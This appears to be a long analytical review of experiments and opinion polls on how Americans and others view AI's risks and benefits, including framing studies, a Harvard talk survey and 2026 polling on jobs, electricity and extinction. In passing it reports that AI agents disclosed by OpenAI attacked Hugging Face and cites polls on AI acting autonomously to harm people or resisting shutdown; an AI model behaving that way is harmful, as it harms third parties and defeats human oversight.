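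The questionnaire is probably the cause. Before reading, participants said whether AI can influence people's opinions and whether humans may come to rely on it too much, which are easy statements to accept. Afterwards they said whether humans might one day be unable to turn AI off, which is harder to accept. Agreement fell in every group, and it fell most among people who had read about recommendation systems, a subject unlikely to reduce fear of losing control of AI. After reading, the danger group averaged 3.07, against 2.44 to 2.88 in the other groups. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the danger group, so there is no Bayes factor for this comparison between groups, but it suggests that the danger text did raise fear of losing control and that the increase didn't show because the later questions were harder to agree with.

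The same weakness affects the before-and-after test on safety testing, where the questions also changed, but here the neutral groups' answers support the published result. These groups answered the same two sets of questions and became more confident, while readers of the danger text became less so, leaving a gap of about half a point. The gap is also about half a point on the social impact question, which stayed the same throughout. But the danger text had no matched version with its warnings removed, so the experiment can't show which of its three articles caused the effect.

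### What the wording changed

Wording had much less effect. With the two technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, with values from 3.82 to 9.17. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years. So the evidence against an effect covers a wide range of questions but is only moderate.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether reading changed how people write. Before and after reading, participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and an AI model counted the human-like phrases. For the texts on language models, the Bayes factor was 17.96 in favour of no difference between the two versions. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that the danger text made people write about AI in more human terms, but the Bayes factor of 2.67 is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

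The sample was younger and more Democratic than the country, and everyone read their packet only once. Someone who reads "the AI thinks" every day for five years might respond differently. The texts also described existing products. The researchers changed verbs and agents but not comparisons with human ability, and readers of both versions of the language-model packet got the same test question about which people the model's answers were comparable to. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether calling a future system "human-level" makes people underestimate how powerful it could be.

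*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports a German experiment in which 862 people read a news-style article about a chatbot that gave patients better answers than doctors did. Some versions described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, some used machine-like wording such as precise and objective, and some did neither. The machine-like wording increased trust in AI, as did stressing progress over risk.

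The two findings may be compatible. Hou and colleagues tried to keep the facts the same in both versions, whereas the German wording also changed the content a little. "Precise" and "warm" name different virtues, and someone who wants correct medical information has a good reason to prefer precision. The German data also warrant some caution, because Silva Luna and colleagues relaxed a planned exclusion rule before analysing them. The rule would have removed anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, which was 73.5% of the participants.

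In a second experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human face and a friendly manner, and others to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a factual style. Here the human-like version did better in some respects, because people felt more strongly that someone was there. Reading that a machine is like a person differs from dealing with one that behaves like a person, so a result about one may not carry over to the other.

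### Risk stories and present harms

Hou and colleagues had reason to expect that a text about AI's dangers would change readers' views. They cite an earlier experiment, published in 2025, in which Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen gave about 3,000 US adults a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article on AI's benefits, others read a parallel article on its risks, and a control group read nothing more. The risks were mostly familiar ones, such as machine errors, surveillance and students never learning to write.

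The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. The article on benefits raised them by half as much. Reading about risks also reduced support for developing AI and slightly increased support for federal regulation, while reading about benefits barely changed support for regulation.

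The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its impatient members were not removed. The difference between the two groups that read articles is more reliable evidence, since the rule applied to both.

A longer-running dispute is whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The experiments took place in the United States, except for half of the second, which took place in the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines with opening sentences about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten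 real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from those harms. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and in the third and largest experiment the estimate was slightly positive.

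Participants also considered present harms more likely than catastrophes whichever headlines they had seen. For individual readers, then, the distraction claim does badly.

Critics of extinction warnings can reply that they were always concerned mainly with institutions rather than individuals. A questionnaire that asks about bias reminds people of it, and respondents can rate one danger highly without rating another lower. But newspapers have limited space on the front page, and a government office that hires staff to study extinction may have fewer left for discrimination cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open. Answering them would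 require records of budgets and parliamentary time, which survey experiments cannot provide.

### An evening at Harvard

Some studies measure opinion before and after an event without a control group. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience the same questions before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put questions and counterarguments to Soares for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes for theirs.

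The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, the researchers could match the earlier and later answers of 89. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using each range's midpoint.

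The change in the median makes the shift look larger than it was. On a scale like this, the median can only move from one midpoint to the next, so a few people near the middle changing their answers can move it 20 points. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and 2 lowered it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' increase.

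Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 for a downward trend among the experts, and rightly call the evidence weak. It is weaker than a Bayes factor of 4 would be, because their ratio compares "no trend" with whichever trend turned out to fit the answers best, so it can never favour "no trend". If two people move up or down at random, the chance that both move down is one in four, and the ratio of 4 to 1 is the inverse of that probability. A Bayes factor that treated every possible trend as equally likely beforehand would be about 1.3.

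The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their responses don't show how the general public would respond. People with no interest in the subject might have changed their views more, since they had more to learn, or might have stopped listening.

The lack of a control group is a separate problem. Little else is likely to have changed these people's views of AI in an hour, so the event probably caused the new answers. But it included a speech, a debate and a room full of other people, and everyone knew which conclusion the speaker favoured. Some may have raised their number because the argument convinced them, and others because they felt they were expected to, although anonymous answers reduce that pressure. A second audience that heard a talk on another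 topic and answered the same questions twice would have helped to separate these explanations. It would also have been better if the speaker had not been one of the two people reporting the results.

### Whether it matters who is speaking

If readers distrust people who sell AI, a warning from scientists should persuade them more than the same warning from executives, though they may not trust AI scientists much either. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences.

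In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either that AI saves energy or that it consumes huge amounts. They attributed each message to a scientist for some participants and to a journalist for others. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group, which read no message, averaged 8.5.

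Good news raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist. Bad news lowered it by 28.4 points from a scientist and 30.4 from a journalist. The choice of speaker made a detectable difference to only one of the many outcomes, the wish to own an AI-enabled fridge. Bad news about energy also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity as a whole, so a message on one narrow subject can affect views of another.

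People also seem willing to accept arguments from a machine. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, which changed their views by almost 10 points. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that it made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the label.

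Neither experiment included a chief executive warning about their own company's product. A journalist and a scientist who report on electricity use have little obvious reason to mislead anyone, so people may have trusted both. The number of speakers might matter too. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI with social benefits. Open letters with long lists of names also rely on widespread agreement to persuade people, although a consensus about danger may work differently from one about benefits.

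Focus groups from the summer of 2026 offer weaker evidence about the effect of naming executives. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the research consultancy Engagious, describes two rounds of discussions about catastrophic risk. The script for the first round referred to Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants tended to dismiss the danger as implausible fearmongering. For the second round, the consultancy replaced the three names with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. If the change of script explains the difference, describing an event that had already happened persuaded people better than citing famous names. But the discussions took place at different times and had no control group, so other factors may have contributed.

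### Messages that change little

Some information about AI's future has little effect on people's views. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive changed the views of 2,440 US adults. According to ScienceBlog, some read that it could come by 2026, others that it would take until 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs, but did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would happen or their support for measures such as retraining.

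Reading that human-level AI may be two years away did not lead participants to expect job losses sooner. Perhaps they did not believe the forecast, or perhaps they believed it but assumed that employers would take decades to respond. A date also gives people less to think about than seven pages of examples. Hou and colleagues' text about AI's dangers likewise changed views of AI's overall value but barely changed views about the replacement of human workers, so opinions about work may be harder to shift than general judgements of whether AI is good or bad.

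People may also believe a warning without acting on it. A headline about extinction may raise someone's estimate of the danger without giving them anything to do about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise them. Messages about risks to jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to become more active on AI, so they have a reason to look for effective messages but no obvious reason to prefer this result. The result also fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider present harms more likely than catastrophes.

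### How long the effects last

Hou and colleagues collected their second set of answers immediately after the reading, and Kestin and Soares collected theirs on the same evening as the talk. The drop of 0.40 points in how good AI seems for society could therefore last or fade within days. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later, along with a control group exposed to the same news in the meantime.

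Repeated exposure could strengthen or weaken the effect of a message. Hou and colleagues suggest that an effect of wording too small for them to detect might build up over years, or matter because it reaches millions of people. But later warnings may have less effect than the first. The Harvard results are consistent with this, since people who had already heard a great deal about the subject changed their views less than those who had heard a little. However, those who had heard more had also chosen to keep reading about it, which might explain the difference. Opposing messages may also cancel out. Most participants in these experiments read only one side, whereas someone who follows the news may see a warning, a rebuttal and a claim that the warning is marketing in the same week.

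Together, the experiments support the claim that a text with substantial content about AI's risks or benefits can change some opinions within minutes, often by about half a point on a five-point scale or a little more on a seven-point one. They give moderate evidence that human-like wording alone has little effect on general opinions of AI in that time. It is still unknown whether years of such wording would have more effect, or whether any of these changes last long enough to appear in opinion polls.

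## What polls find about hopes and fears

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, but nearly all of the increase came in one year. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives six years of answers to the same question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

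| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 (22–28 June) | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT became widely known and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, but the surveys can't show whether either caused the jump. Since then the share of people who are more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%, and changes that small could be due to chance alone. Pollsters report this uncertainty as a margin of error, the range within which a figure would usually fall if only the random choice of respondents varied.

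Series like this are valuable because, as Our World in Data points out, most surveys of opinion on AI were done only once. But feelings may still be changing despite the plateau, since someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is much more concerned now would give the same answer both times.

Other pollsters did find a recent rise in pessimism. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026 the figure was 55%, according to its report *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. On net, more of the rise came from people who previously had no opinion than from people who had expected more good.

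### American opinion in 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans in 2026 whether AI would be good or bad overall. In every case more people expected harm than good.

| Question | When | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on society over 20 years | 17–23 February | 16% | 40% |
| Impact on the US over 10 years | 17 February–20 March | 17% | 42% |
| More good or more harm in your daily life | 19–23 March | 34% | 55% |
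| Impact on the US over 10 years | 16 June–19 July | 18% | 39% |
| More good or more harm in general | 2026 | 9% | 39% |
| More good or more harm in your daily life | September | 34% | 53% |

The 20-year question comes from a Pew survey summarised in University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. The summary also reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. The 10-year question comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers surveys of 1,330 adults in the spring and 1,320 in the summer. Quinnipiac asked by telephone about daily life, and its March sample was 1,397 adults.

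In the Annenberg surveys, about a third of people expected the good and the bad to balance. Quinnipiac did not give people that option, which probably raised both of its figures.

Gallup and Bentley University survey Americans every year on whether AI does more harm than good in general. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think it does more harm rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. This large one-year rise returned the figure to about its 2023 level of 40%. Adults under 30 were less negative than the country as a whole in 2023, at 30%. Their figure fell to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, the highest in the four years.

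The share of young adults who have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, the share with at least some trust fell only from 31% to 27%.

Gallup also asked Americans to compare AI with humans at particular tasks, such as driving a car or giving medical advice. They still rate AI as worse than people at every task included in both the 2023 and 2026 polls. The share who think so has fallen by seven points for driving and five for medical advice, but most of those who changed now think AI is about as good as a person. The fears in these polls therefore don't depend on believing that AI already outperforms people.

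A negative answer does not always mean strong feeling, either. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults choose as many words as they liked to describe their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

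The voters who fear extinction but don't rank AI highly may be less inconsistent than they seem. Some probably think nobody can do anything about it. Others may quickly answer "likely" to a question they had not considered before.

### What people hope for and what they fear

Annenberg asked about AI's effects over the next ten years in 13 areas, seven in the spring and six in the summer. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one.

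| Area | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Government services | 24% | 31% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| The creative arts | 22% | 43% |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% |
| Environmental protection | 15% | 48% |
| Competition with China | 5% | 43% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 12% | 51% |
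| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
| Privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

People are much less sure about AI in medical care than in medical research. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 43% said AI would do more good than harm in health care, and 45% expected more harm. If an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% would still want to rely on both, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust. But wanting both is also sensible if the doctor and the machine make different mistakes, so the 14% who would rely only on the less accurate human are better evidence of distrust.

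Many Americans have both hopes and fears about the use of AI in science. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% of Americans expect the use of AI in science and technology to improve the average person's life, while 34.9% expect the opposite. The survey also found that 69.5% expect harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expect valuable ones. Those figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the public must expect both. About two thirds think AI will let humanity "push beyond its current limits", and 59.4% think it will cross boundaries that should not be crossed.

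In a survey on AI's place in everyday life, Pew Research Center (2025) found that Americans were fairly open to AI for forecasting the weather and developing medicines, but most did not want it to play a part in religion or matchmaking. Far more people thought AI would weaken than strengthen people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. People seem to want AI for analysing large amounts of data but resist it in activities where they value human contact.

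People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs nationally than on their own jobs. In the Gallup survey, 79% thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Yet only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%.

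Tamilla Triantoro, who studies business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggests that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out in it themselves. Most people may also be right on both counts, because if AI removed one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs but nine in ten workers would keep theirs. Answers also vary with the threat that pollsters name. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or having their hours cut, which is a milder outcome than obsolescence.

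Electricity is a newer worry. Quinnipiac found in March that Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of the opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. In Annenberg's poll, more people expected harm to jobs (58%) than to household bills (38%). The poll RealClearPolling describes made people pick a single top concern, while Annenberg's respondents rated every area. A power bill arrives each month, so it may come to mind first even for someone who thinks job losses will do more damage.

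### Survival, misuse and control

In September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for slower development, pollsters asked more directly about catastrophe. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

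A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults earlier that month had a similar result. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% thought the risk very small or zero. Futurism reported these figures under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The poll doesn't support "terrified", since someone can think there is a moderate chance of disaster, as many people do about nuclear war, without feeling terror.

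When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Because people had to choose, some of the 52% may also fear autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans in a poll published on 18 September worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the people who run AI companies, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. Yet just 26% of people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". That may give the leaders too much credit, since many people feared AI before September. Someone who distrusts a company also has more reason to believe it when it admits that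 its product is dangerous than when it advertises the benefits.

Quinnipiac also asked people to choose among four options for how fast US companies should develop AI. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

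CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. In the Politico poll, by contrast, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Some people who would accept a pause probably choose a milder option when a pollster offers one. About three quarters of Americans want AI development to be slower than it is now, but the polls differ on how many want it to stop completely.

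Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, also from September. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, President Trump's main argument against slowing down.

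### Before and after the September warnings

These results have encouraged the idea that the September warnings frightened the public. To test it, we need questions that the same pollster asked in the same words before and after the warnings. Very few exist, so the table below also includes one topic on which different pollsters used similar wording.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
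| AI is moving too fast | 63% (February), 71% (May), 63% (July) | 64% (September) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity: liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity: conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

Quinnipiac's question about daily life is the cleanest comparison, and it shows no increase in pessimism. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is about 3.3 × √2, or 4.7 points. The true change could then be anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3, which would rule out a large increase.

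It doesn't rule out a jump in fear of disaster, because someone who became frightened of rogue AI agents in September might still expect AI to keep helping with emails and homework. Quinnipiac did not ask its survival question in March, so the 73% can't be compared with an earlier figure. But 80% said in March that they were concerned about AI in general, so concern was already high.

Views on the pace of AI hardly changed either. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov found 71% on 9–11 May (YouGov, 2026) and 63% on 25–27 July, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. AP-NORC found 64% in September. The wording and the share of people who were unsure varied between polls, so these results could easily miss a change of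 a few points, but not one of 15 or 20 points.

The largest change is in fear of human extinction. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 concern had risen by 19 points among liberals but had not changed among conservatives.

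But that comparison spans more than three years. YouGov (2025) had already found such concern rising between March 2025 and later that year, so the September warnings may explain some of the increase but can't explain all of it. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a poll taken on 18–21 September, and in the same week YouGov reported growing worry in Britain.

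Opinion on AI can change enough in a few months for polls to detect it. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, an increase of 11.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6). Over the same four months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could easily be due to chance. People may find it easier to react to a proposed building nearby than to a warning about the future of humanity. Many may also have missed the warnings, as most members of Engagious's focus groups had missed the Hugging Face incident.

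Annenberg is well placed to find out whether the summer's events changed opinion. It interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, and the second ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. If it asked them the same questions again, it could compare each person's answers before and after the events, and so distinguish a real shift in opinion from a difference between two samples.

### Differences between countries

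Americans are more negative about AI than people in most other countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) draws on the AI Monitor, a survey of 32 countries. Most Americans called AI's current impact on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. They were more likely than people in any other surveyed country to think AI would make their country's economy worse. People in Canada, Australia and Great Britain were also more nervous and less excited than most, while people in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited.

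Pew found a similar spread when it asked people in 25 countries about their concern and excitement, in a survey published in October 2025 as *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The figure was about half in the United States and Italy, and 16% in South Korea.

Ipsos attributes American pessimism about AI to distrust. It argues that people who already believe the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful" see AI as one more thing that will benefit someone else. Quinnipiac's March poll of Americans fits this explanation. People with household incomes above $200,000 were the only group in which more expected good than harm from AI in daily life, by 52% to 41%. Among those with incomes below $50,000, 60% expected harm and 26% good. But a pattern within one country can't explain a difference between countries. To explain that difference,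 Ipsos would need to show that people are most negative about AI in the countries where they trust their institutions least.

Americans may also like AI less because it has helped them less at work. Ipsos found that 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries. But this gap could also arise because people who dislike AI use it less. Fear for their own jobs is a poor explanation, because American workers were less likely than people elsewhere to expect AI to replace them.

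### Age, sex, party and use of AI

Figures for groups within a country are less certain than those for the whole, because each group is smaller. The margin of error for a result near 50% is roughly:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(D × 0.25 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of people and D is the design effect, which accounts for the uncertainty added by weighting the sample to match the population. For Annenberg's summer survey, with 1,320 people and a design effect of 1.67, the formula gives a margin of error of 3.5 points. For the 213 people aged 18 to 29, it gives nearly 9 points if the design effect is the same. The fall in that group's pessimism from 53% in the spring to 47% in the summer is therefore almost no evidence of a real change in opinion.

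It is much better established that young adults are more negative about AI than old ones, since several pollsters have found this independently. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those over 64. Young people are also more likely than the old to use AI. *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which covers Pew's February survey, reports that 66% of adults under 30 had used chatbots. In that age group, 14% expected AI to have a positive effect and 48% a negative one.

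Worry about jobs is the obvious explanation. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z adults (born from 1997 onwards) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs had risen by 13 points in a year.

However, young adults are not the most worried about their own jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of them were worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. That question would miss a student who fears never being hired, so jobs may still be part of the answer. The age gap was wider on the environment (32 points) than on employment (19 points). Among adults under 30, 67% expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of those over 64.

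Women are considerably more negative about AI than men. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 61% of women and 49% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, while 26% of women and 42% of men expected more good. The gap was similar for health care. Among employed people, 36% of men and 28% of women used AI at work, but this can't explain the whole gap in views. Even if everyone who used AI at work were favourable and nobody else were, the gap in favourable views would be only 8 points, and it was actually 16. The polls provide little evidence on what explains the rest.

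In 2023 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. In 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans on most measures. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

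The change of president is a likely cause. Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI down, and Democrats may be reacting to that. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) supports this, because the shift is in confidence in the US government to regulate AI, which ought to depend on who runs the government. But Trump's presidency can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats' worries were already growing before he returned in 2025. Fear of extinction also rose among liberals, though it has less to do with who is in office.

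Even so, AI divides the parties less than most subjects do. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on regulating AI, at 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. In the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

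People who use AI often are the least negative about it. Among those who had used it many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% told Annenberg in the summer that it would be good for the country and 29% that it would be bad. Among people who had not used it at all, the figures were 9% and 54%. Using AI may lead people to like it, but it is equally possible that people who already like AI choose to use it more.

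Trends over time count against the companies' version. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points. Gallup also found that opinion worsened as familiarity grew. Knowing more about AI does not seem to calm people either. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also far more likely to be excited (44% to 12%).

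## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In an NBC News poll in early March 2026, 57% of American voters said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and 34% said the opposite. In May, the polling company Verasight found an almost even split, with 37% negative and 35% positive. Each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, so chance alone would rarely make the results differ by more than 4 or 5 points, but the negative shares differ by 20. Both figures can be accurate because the pollsters asked different groups of people different questions.

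### Benefits against risks

NBC News (2026) asked registered voters to choose between two statements, that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or that the risks outweigh the benefits. It offered no middle answer and recorded "a little of both" only when someone volunteered it. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports how far adults agreed with the statement "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks." They could answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed.

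| Answer | NBC | Verasight |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 34% | 35% |
| Both, neither or not sure | 9% | 27% |
| Risks outweigh benefits (NBC), or disagree (Verasight) | 57% | 37% |

A neutral option seems to take people from both sides, even though the favourable shares in the two polls are almost identical. In another NBC question, the same voters rated their feelings about AI on a scale that included "neutral", and 27% chose it, the same share as in Verasight's survey. On that scale 26% were positive and 46% negative, which is 8 and 11 points lower than on the question without a neutral answer. Feelings about AI are not the same as a judgement about risks and benefits, but the comparison suggests that the neutral option might explain about half of the 20-point gap between the polls' pessimistic shares.

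The difference in population explains little. Even if only two thirds of American adults were registered to vote, 57% of registered voters would be 38% of all adults, which exceeds Verasight's 37% without counting any unregistered adults. Unregistered adults also tend to be young, and young people like AI less. According to The Washington Times (2026), men aged 18 to 34 in the NBC poll rated AI at −44 (positive minus negative) and women of that age at −41, while men over 50 rated it at +2. Including more young people should have made Verasight's result more negative.

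The wording probably matters more. Verasight stated only the favourable view, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. NBC set the two views against each other, which makes that tendency less likely to affect the answers. The pollsters also found respondents differently, with NBC reaching voters by telephone or text message and Verasight using a standing panel that it recruits partly through online targeting. Two polls can't show how much each difference contributed. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to give each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

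### The effect over 20 years

Survey results differ more on AI's effects over the next two decades. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 16% of adults expected the effect on society to be positive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 42% of the public expected a positive effect on the United States in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI forecasts.

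Pew had already asked about the United States in 2024, and The Next Web (2026) gives the result as 17% positive, so the change from "society" to "the United States" is not the reason for the difference.

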